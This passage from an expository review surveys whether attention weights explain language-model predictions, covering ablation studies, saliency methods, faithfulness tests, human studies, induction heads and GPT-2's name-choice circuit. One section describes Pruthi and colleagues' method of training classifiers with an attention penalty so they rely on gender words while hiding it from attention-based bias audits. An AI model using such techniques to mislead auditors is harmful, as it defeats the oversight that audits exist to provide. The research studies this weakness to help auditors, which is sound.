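Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought the negative results came from testing the wrong tasks. When a recurrent network classifies a single text, each word's attention score depends only on that word's vector and fixed learned parameters. Vashishth and colleagues argue that such a layer is a gate that turns the signal from each position up or down. In translation, by contrast, the weights also depend on the translation so far, and in tasks with two texts, on the other text.

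To see how much attention matters in each case, they replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, either throughout training and testing or only in testing:

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform throughout | Uniform only in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, accuracy | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| SNLI, accuracy | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Translating image captions, BLEU | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

The design of the network explains its low accuracy on SNLI when the attention weights are uniform. The classifier receives only the weighted sum of vectors from the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the output only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the classifier receives no information about the second sentence. The task has three possible answers, so an accuracy of 33.9% is almost exactly what guessing would give.

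*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) used a recurrent network that passes information from both sentences to the classifier. On SNLI, the network scored 80.4% with uniform attention and 80.7% with learned attention. Even with two texts, then, whether a model needs attention depends on whether the information has another route to the output.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. These judgements measure only plausibility. People said yes for 84% of IMDb reviews with the original weights and for 12% after the researchers shuffled the weights, but the network still classified 84% of the reviews correctly after shuffling. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about very short stories, shuffling reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 24%, so attention clearly mattered to the answers there.

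### From recurrent networks to transformers

These results don't directly show what happens in a transformer, which has many heads and layers. Vashishth and colleagues therefore trained BERT on the same kinds of classification tasks and shuffled its attention weights in more and more layers. This time performance fell substantially even on single texts. They explain that in BERT a token's weight depends on which token is attending to it, so the gate argument doesn't apply.

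That result shows that BERT depends on its attention weights, but not that the weights identify the words that led to a decision. Shuffling also breaks every head that attends to neighbouring words or separator tokens, so the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

Neely and colleagues trained DistilBERT with uniform rather than learned attention. Its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.9% on IMDb film reviews, and from 77.9% to 59.9% on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Even a transformer seems able to classify film reviews without most of its learned attention, so the contrast between tasks in recurrent networks partly carries over to transformers.

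A gentler intervention keeps each head's usual attention pattern but stops the pattern from changing with the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged each head's attention map over many texts and used that fixed average for every input. They tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and trained only a small classifier on top of each. With every map fixed, scores fell by 8% on average and never by more than 20%. Fixing half of the maps caused almost no loss.

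For example, when RoBERTa-base's attention maps were made the same for every text, it still classified 87% of sentences from film reviews correctly, down from 91%. Those maps could not explain why the model labeled one sentence positive and another negative. Input-specific attention mattered more for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The score on that task fell from 0.47 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance.

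Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations drawn from attention maps may therefore not be crucial to these models' success. But the best-performing models lost the most performance when their maps were held constant, so the result may not hold for much stronger models. The models' own parameters also stayed frozen, and training a whole model for one task could change how much it relies on attention.

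### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova see existing saliency methods, such as gradients and leaving words out, as a simpler alternative to attention for finding the input words that mattered most. They point out that the person who needs the answer is usually a developer trying to understand or improve a model, who cares more about faithfulness than plausibility. They argue that there is no reason to use attention for this goal and this user.

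They don't think convenience is a good reason to use attention as an explanation either. Attention weights are easy to extract, but a developer can compute gradients with one line of code and only one additional backward pass through the model. They also find it ironic to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, because if gradients are good enough to be the standard, a developer could just use them.

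A developer still has to choose the right saliency method. Bastings and Filippova distinguish the output's sensitivity to a change in a word from the word's actual contribution to the output. If a model computes 3*a* + *b*, its output is more sensitive to *a*, but when *a* is 0 and *b* is 2, the whole output comes from *b*. The gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input gives the contribution.

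Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may be useful for other goals or users. They cite an experiment in which people finished a task faster using attention weights that researchers had trained for the purpose. They also admit that saliency methods can be unreliable, and that a single number per word can never fully explain a deep network's decision because it doesn't show how the words interacted.

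### The measures disagree too

Neely and colleagues checked whether saliency methods agree with one another. They compared integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT, and two ways of approximating Shapley values. They also used raw attention weights for the recurrent network and rollout for DistilBERT.

| Average Kendall's tau | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods with one another | 0.428 | 0.109 |
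| Attention with saliency methods | 0.181 | 0.166 |

In the recurrent network, the saliency methods agree fairly well with one another but not with attention, much as Jain and Wallace found. In DistilBERT, the saliency methods agree with one another even less than they agree with rollout. A tau of 0.109 means that two methods rank a pair of words the same way about 55% of the time, barely more often than two random rankings would. Rejecting attention because of low agreement would therefore mean rejecting nearly all of these methods too.

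Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations this way. A review may contain a few decisive words and many others whose ranking by importance means nothing, and if two words contradict each other, neither is clearly more important. Several different rankings could therefore be equally faithful. This undermines Jain and Wallace's first premise for transformers, though it leaves their results for recurrent networks largely intact. It doesn't answer Bastings and Filippova's main objection that an attention weight describes only one step in computing the output.

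Researchers agree less on what should replace the comparison. In 2021, Neely and colleagues recommended a set of diagnostic tests. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues advised trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit their intuition. Such a check would test plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see. A method that measures a word's contribution has to define the word's absence, for instance by deleting it, masking it, or replacing it with an average vector, and each choice can give a different answer. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. They therefore ask researchers to report these choices with the scores, and offer a ten-item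 checklist for doing so. Their survey doesn't cover attention maps, but anyone who uses saliency scores to check a map makes the same assumptions.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled whether attention explains predictions. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues thought the dispute was unlikely to be resolved soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya still described the question as contested. They noted that the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers, and that many relied on correlations rather than on changing the attention and checking a predicted effect. People continue to use attention maps. For example, *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) cites both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter, then uses the maps to study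 how English-Hindi chatbots draw on their sources.

More of the work now tests explanations of large generative models by changing their input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, ranks the sentences of a prompt by importance and replaces them one by one with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important. It then measures how quickly the output's probability falls under Llama 3 or Qwen 3. Replacing whole sentences avoids leaving broken ones behind, but a prompt full of end-of-sequence tokens is still an unusual input.

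Many such tests use two complementary measures. Sufficiency is high if the important words alone are enough to preserve the output, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them changes it a lot. In a softer version of these tests, each word's score is the probability of keeping it for sufficiency, or of removing it for comprehensiveness:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

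Each $\Delta$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones, and $\Delta_0$ is the change when the entire input is blank.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this version. On IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, while last-layer attention had only 0.052. The random scores did better only because the model saw more of the review. They were larger on average, so the test kept about 80 words with them and only 17 with attention.

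To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word *i*, and *m* is the number of words. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan vary $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

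They applied the corrected test to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. For sufficiency, last-layer attention averaged 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, clearly better than random scores (0.427 and 0.365) and close to the best methods (0.505 and 0.467). For comprehensiveness, attention averaged 0.768 and 0.507, about the same as random scores (0.779 and 0.499). Keeping the words with the most attention therefore helped preserve the output, but removing them changed it about as much as removing random words did.

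Huang and Chan's method, which combines attention with gradients, had the best average comprehensiveness in both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. But the methods generally beat random scores only at values of $\pi$ above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods rank the wrong words highest.

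## A model trained to hide its use of gender

Some researchers have used attention weights to check classifiers for bias. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained several classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies. They deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr". To find other words that might reveal gender, they trained a recurrent network to predict gender from the edited biographies and added up its attention weights for each word. "Women", "husband" and "mother" had some of the highest totals. An occupation classifier trained on the edited texts gave "women" more attention than one trained on the full texts, and they took this as a sign that it used such words as proxies for gender.

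An audit like this assumes that attention shows which words a classifier uses. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed how a developer could defeat such an audit. They trained classifiers that rely on gender words while giving them almost no attention.

### Surgeons and physicians

Pruthi and colleagues used the same biographies, but only those of surgeons and other physicians. More than 80% of the surgeons were men. To make gender more useful for the task, they kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male non-surgeons, so men made up more than 97% of the remaining surgeons.

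The reported accuracy is 96.4% with gender words and 93.8% without. These figures seem to come from different networks, but every network tested lost between 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points without the gender words. The loss is small, presumably because other words also reveal the occupation. But the test set has 5,037 biographies, so 2.5 points is about 126 biographies, which is too many to attribute to chance.

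### A penalty on attention

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its error $\mathcal{L}$ on the task. Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the attention on a chosen set of words *I*, here the gender words:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.72 if gender words get 51.4% of the attention and 0.013 if they get 1.3%. The network can avoid most of the penalty by moving its attention elsewhere, as long as this doesn't increase its error too much. This penalty targets particular words, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries only had to attend differently from another network.

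The simplest network in the experiment multiplies each word's vector by an attention weight and classifies the sum, so no information moves between words beforehand. The others were a recurrent network and BERT. These are the results with $\lambda = 1$:

| Network | Accuracy without gender words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention to gender words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
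|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest network | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| Recurrent network | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| BERT, mean over heads | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
| BERT, maximum over heads | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |

For BERT, the researchers measured the attention from [CLS] to gender words. They penalised either the mean over the heads or, in case an auditor checked the heads one by one, the largest value in any head. Before the manipulation, heads gave gender words 13.9% of their attention on average, about twice those words' 6.5% share of the text, but the maximum was 99.7%.

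In standard BERT, other words can take in information from "she", and [CLS] can then get it from them. Pruthi and colleagues blocked this route in their experiment by letting gender words attend only to gender words and all other words only to each other. [CLS] could attend to everything, but no other token could attend to [CLS]. The vector at "medicine" therefore never contained information from "she", and [CLS] had to get it from the gender words themselves. Hiding the use of gender should be easier in standard BERT, because the information can reach [CLS] by more routes.

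It is less clear how the restricted BERT still used gender, because Pruthi and colleagues did not trace the information through the model. If longer vectors alone made up for the fall in attention from 13.9% to 0.001%, they would need to be about 14,000 times as long. That seems unlikely in a model that rescales its vectors in every layer. The researchers also don't specify whether the penalty covered all layers. If it covered only the last, the information could have reached [CLS] in an earlier layer and stayed there through the residual connection.

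A second task gives stronger evidence that the networks still used the penalised words. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as female or male using only their pronouns. Without the pronouns, accuracy was between 63.3% and 72.8%. With the pronouns and the penalty, every network scored at least 99.2%, although the pronouns received at most 0.8% of the attention.

The manipulation did not always work. In one task, the researchers attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review. BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%, but the simplest network's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. In another task, the networks predicted from recommendation letters whether a student had been admitted to a graduate programme, and the researchers penalised attention to the student's rank and percentile. The recurrent network's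 accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.2%, about the same as that of a network that never saw those numbers, so its low attention to them may have meant that it had stopped using them.

### How the information gets through

To find out how the networks stayed accurate despite the penalty, Pruthi and colleagues took networks trained on the pronoun task and set their remaining attention to pronouns to zero. The recurrent network still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. Its recurrent layers had already copied the pronouns' gender information to neighbouring positions, so it could get the gender from the vector of a word that doesn't itself indicate gender.

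The simplest network can't do this, and its accuracy dropped to about 50%. It had depended on the tiny attention weights that were left. During training, its vectors for the pronouns had grown much longer, which offset the small weights. In the surgeon task, for example, a vector with 1.3% of the attention would have to be about 40 times as long to contribute as much as it did with 51.4%.

Measuring the lengths of the weighted vectors would probably expose the simplest network but not the recurrent one, where the vectors have ordinary lengths and the column labels are misleading.

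The penalty also worked on English-to-German translation, where it targeted the English word corresponding to each German one. Attention to that word fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. In simpler tasks, such as reversing a sequence, some maps shifted one or two positions away from the correct word and others put all the attention on the first position, depending on the network's random starting values.

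### What three readers concluded

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies and the predictions recurrent networks had made from them, with the words shaded to show the attention weights. The students did not know about the research. Each student judged whether gender had influenced the prediction in 50 examples from each of three networks. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

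| Network | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three networks were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. People had little trust in the adversarial network because it usually put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word. The network trained with the penalty still put attention on sensible words such as "medicine", so its maps looked believable.

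The study is very small. Each average rating comes from three answers, so the difference between 3.00 and 2.67 is one person answering one step lower on the scale. The students agreed almost perfectly about gender, but the instructions had told them that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction. The results show that people who accept this premise can be misled, but not how many auditors would accept it.

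### What this means for ordinary models

Pruthi and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can use a word while giving it little attention. It doesn't show that the attention maps of ordinarily trained models are misleading in this way. The ordinary networks gave gender words about half of their attention in two of the three designs, and the students suspected that gender played a part.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, object that a network trained with a different objective is no longer the standard network whose explanations are in question. They therefore tested ordinary networks by repeatedly masking the words with the highest importance scores, retraining the network and recalculating the scores. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than when random words are masked. They found that faithfulness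 depended on both the model and the task, and that no measure, including attention, was consistently better than the others.

Their objection is fair for ordinary training, but it doesn't much reassure an auditor, who usually can't check how a company trained its model.

Attention weights can also be misleading when a model has not been trained to hide anything, at least on artificial data. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a recurrent network trained on beer reviews with random labels. The researchers changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so only the articles could reveal the label. The network was over 97% accurate, yet articles received just 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

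High attention to gender words is still a good reason to investigate a model, as it was in the doctor and nurse example. To clear a model, an auditor needs a test that doesn't depend on attention. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran such a test in the same study. They removed first names, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and counted how many predicted occupations changed. The predictions changed in 4.6% of cases for the recurrent network with attention and in as many as 12.2% for another classifier. A penalty on attention would not hide a model's use of gender from this test, because the test compares only inputs and outputs.

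Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the gender-word manipulation on a current large language model. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also used adversarial training, but on recurrent networks and to make their attention differ from an ordinary network's. It is therefore unknown how much such a penalty would reduce accuracy in a model with thousands of heads.

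### What people do with attention highlights

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps someone do something. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this criterion "utility" and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Users might find a highlighted text convincing without making better decisions with it.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict when a model will be right or wrong. They divided 180 participants into nine groups. Eight groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and one saw none. The five groups that saw what the paper calls attention-based explanations did not do significantly better than the group that saw none. Explanations worked better when they were based on concepts, such as stripes, or on what would have changed the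 decision.

Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about attention weights in language models, because its participants looked at photographs of birds and its classifier was an image network without attention heads. The "attention" maps came from methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad, which estimate how much each part of the image matters to the output. If anything, the result is evidence against the kind of saliency method that Bastings and Filippova recommend instead of attention.

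In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) asked 100 employees of a data science firm to classify film texts by sentiment or genre. They shaded the words according to attention from [CLS] in the last layer of DistilBERT, a language model, or according to LIME, SHAP or random numbers. People took 10.5 seconds on average to judge a review's sentiment with attention shading, compared with 11.2 seconds with random shading. They were also faster with attention shading in only one of the two genre tasks. Overall, attention did about as well as LIME and SHAP. The study shows that the highlights can speed up reading, but it used only texts that DistilBERT had classified correctly, so it did not test whether they help people notice a model's mistakes.

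Predicting a model's answers is a harder test. In *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), a "student" model learns to imitate a BERT sentiment classifier from its answers and highlighted words, then predicts its answers on new reviews without highlights. When the student was another BERT trained on 1,000 reviews, it matched the classifier 91.5% of the time without explanations, 92.6% with integrated gradients and 93.9% with attention, the best of the seven methods for this student. This suggests ordinary attention contains useful information, although words that reveal a review's sentiment would help a student learn the task whether or not the classifier relied on them.

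Human students did not benefit from the explanations. Thirty crowdworkers each saw 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the classifier's answers on 20 reviews without them. They were right 69% of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68% after LIME highlights and 75% after random ones. With only about ten people per group, none of the differences was statistically significant.

In a more realistic setting, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts sort 1,000 medical articles by study type with help from XLNet, a language model related to BERT. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, they report that the experts generally rated the words highlighted by attention as unhelpful, but rated the model's predicted probability above 4 out of 5 on average. For systematic reviews, words with a coloured background scored 2.58 and words with bars under them scored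 only 1.75, even though people can usually compare lengths more precisely than colours. The attention weights came from the same model in both cases, so the difference in ratings reflects the design of the display.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation pictures, such as SHAP plots and saliency maps, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The study did not include attention maps, and it measured how well people felt they understood the AI system but did not test whether they were right.

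## A head that continues repeated text: checking a pattern by intervention

Pruthi and colleagues showed that training can make a model's attention maps hide what the model uses. In ordinary models, however, researchers have altered the heads behind some attention patterns and found that the heads did roughly what their maps suggested. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues repeated text. If "Captain Flint" appears early in a story, an induction head makes "Flint" a more likely next token when "Captain" appears again.

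Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described these heads in GPT-style models with only one or two layers and no feed-forward networks. The models were simple enough that the researchers could work out much of what each head does from its learned matrices, instead of relying on attention maps alone.

### How two heads continue a repeated text

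The general pattern is A B … A, where the model should now predict B. In "Captain Flint laughed. Captain", A is "Captain" and B is "Flint". The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current vector, which leaves a mark:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
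| 1 | Captain | (none) |
| 2 | Flint | comes after "Captain" |
| 3 | laughed | comes after "Flint" |
| 4 | . | comes after "laughed" |
| 5 | Captain | comes after "." |

The later head is the induction head. Its query at position 5 matches keys that contain the mark "comes after 'Captain'". Only "Flint", at position 2, has that mark, so it gets most of the attention, and the head raises the probability of "Flint" as the next token. A one-layer model can't do this, because an earlier layer has to add the marks before the induction head computes its keys. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing, like the heads with attention sinks.

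Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The tokens had no meaningful relation to one another, but the induction heads still attended to whatever had followed the current token the last time it appeared. This ruled out readings such as a head that links titles to surnames, which the line from "Captain" to "Flint" on a map could easily suggest.

The earlier head is harder to understand from its map, which is just a diagonal line and doesn't show that another head depends on the marks. Elhage and colleagues call induction heads an "object lesson" in how reading attention patterns can both inform and mislead.

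They later corrected part of their account because a bug in their software had distorted a diagram of which heads depend on which. In the corrected version, the head that attends to the previous token is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues split a head into two parts that can be studied separately. If $x_i$ is the vector at token *i* when it enters the layer, then

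$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the learned query and key matrices and determines the scores, and therefore the attention weights. The matrix $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices and determines what the head adds to a token's vector once the weights are fixed. An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and nothing about $W_{OV}$.

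*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) disables a head by setting its output to zero while leaving its queries, keys and softmax alone. The head's attention map is therefore unchanged, although the head no longer contributes anything.

The split also explains some odd errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and $W_{OV}$ turns "keep" into higher scores for "mind" and "bay". But $W_{OV}$ receives only the vector at "keep", so its output is the same whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the learned matrices. An attention map would show the same line back to "keep" for all four phrases.

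In an induction head, $W_{OV}$ must copy, meaning that attending to a token raises the probability of that same token. Copying is common and doesn't by itself make a head an induction head. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to copy, but none could use the two-step mechanism.

### Evidence from training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether these heads matter in models that do more than repeat random tokens. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that followed the current one earlier in the text and raises that token's score.

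They also studied the broader question of how models use earlier text to improve later predictions, which is called in-context learning. They measured it by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference was below 0.15 at first and rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

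The errors changed as expected from the mechanism. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after it had occurred once, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in general, and induction heads are only one result. To test the connection more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key:

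$$k_j' = \sigma\, k_j + (1 - \sigma)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, a head no longer needs an earlier head to mark each token with its predecessor. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. This is good evidence that the mechanism is enough to produce the improvement, though a large model could also use other mechanisms.

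### Evidence from removing heads

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in total, from models at different stages of training. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They summarised the strength of all their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
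|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

They did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passes the test on random tokens also attends from a French or German translation to the English word that should come next. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0", where the number encodes whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These heads seem to match both identical and similar things, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

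Later experiments removed induction heads from larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences that models could predict only by learning their structure from the context. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

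Attention is only part of the mechanism, even in small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effect of removing the strongest induction head from each of eight open models. In the smallest, Pythia 70M, removing the head changed the score on a copying test by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer changed it by 2.16. The paper therefore attributes in-context learning to circuits that include induction heads, without ranking attention above the feed-forward networks.

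The answer also depends on what in-context learning means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better predictions get later in a text. Other researchers give a model a few worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and test it on a new one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that this ability depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task, and that few of these are also induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms the difference in three models, where removing function-vector heads did more harm to learning from examples and removing induction heads did more harm to the improvement later in a text. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis has therefore held up better for the measure they used than for learning from examples, which is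 what many people mean by in-context learning.

### How GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John

An induction head explains a general tendency, whereas *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain one kind of decision from beginning to end. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". On sentences like this, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

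They looked for a circuit, meaning a set of model parts that together carry out the task, and found one with 26 heads. The main roles are these:

| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | mark "went" as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
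| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | the same signal, by way of the mark |
| Inhibition heads | last "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | last "to" | "Mary" | raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | last "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |

Unexpectedly, the useful part of the induction heads' output in this circuit is a signal about the position of the first "John". In simple repetition, attending to "went" would make "went" a more likely next word.

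### Replacing one head's output

Wang and colleagues found these roles by working backwards from the prediction. To test a head, they ran GPT-2 on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They then repeated the first run, but replaced that head's output with its output from the second run. The two sentences have the same structure, so the replacement mainly removes information about the names.

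Such a change would normally affect every later head. To measure only its direct effect on the prediction, the researchers held the outputs of all other heads at their values from the original run. This method, called path patching, extends the causal mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias.

Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer and head, counting from 0) greatly reduced the preference for "Mary". The attention maps of these heads, called name movers, suggested why, since the heads gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues then checked what the heads copy by computing what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

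Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead increased the preference for "Mary". These heads attend to names just as the name movers do, but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Someone comparing the attention maps of heads 10.0 and 10.7 would probably give both the same role. Wang and colleagues guess that these negative heads keep GPT-2 from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers next asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". This time they let the replaced output affect only the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. Replacing all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These inhibition heads give 51% of their attention to the second "John", so on a map they would look like evidence that GPT-2 is about to output "John".

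In another round of replacements, the researchers traced the inhibition heads' information back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, varying position and name separately. Replacing the outputs of these earlier heads with ones from sentences with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of replacing the inhibition heads themselves. When the sentences had different names in the same positions, the effect was under 8%. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it was.

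### Backup heads and gaps in the explanation

Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The preference for the right name fell by only 5%, far less than it would if the answer depended on those three heads alone, because other heads had taken over. The researchers identified eight of these backup name movers, four of which closely resembled ordinary name movers. The other four behaved differently before the removal. For example, two of them attended equally to both names and copied both.

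Some BERT heads that seemed dispensable may have had backups too. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

In a test of the whole circuit, with every head outside it disabled, GPT-2 kept 87% of its average preference for the right name. This is a strong result, but a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

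A stricter test compared the circuit with the full model after the same heads were removed from both. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. They did when the heads were chosen at random or by role. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads that produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original preference of 3.56. The explanation also leaves out the feed-forward networks, although GPT-2 can't do the task when all of those after the first layer are disabled.

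Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict a new kind of mistake. The circuit depends on detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating the other name should disrupt it. In one test, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, whom GPT-2 has to name. With the extra sentence about Mary, both names occur twice. GPT-2 gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23.4% of such texts, compared with 0.7% of texts without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

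### What observation alone cannot establish

In their 2026 review of experiments that alter heads, Kadem and Zheng argue that looking at attention patterns is a good way to form hypotheses but can't show whether a pattern drives the output or merely occurs alongside it. They cite Jain and Wallace's finding that very different weights can give the same prediction. The name-choice circuit provides a simpler reason, since two heads can attend to the same word while one promotes it and the other suppresses it. The review itself describes head 9.9 as suppressing the right name, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it is one of the three heads that promote that name most.

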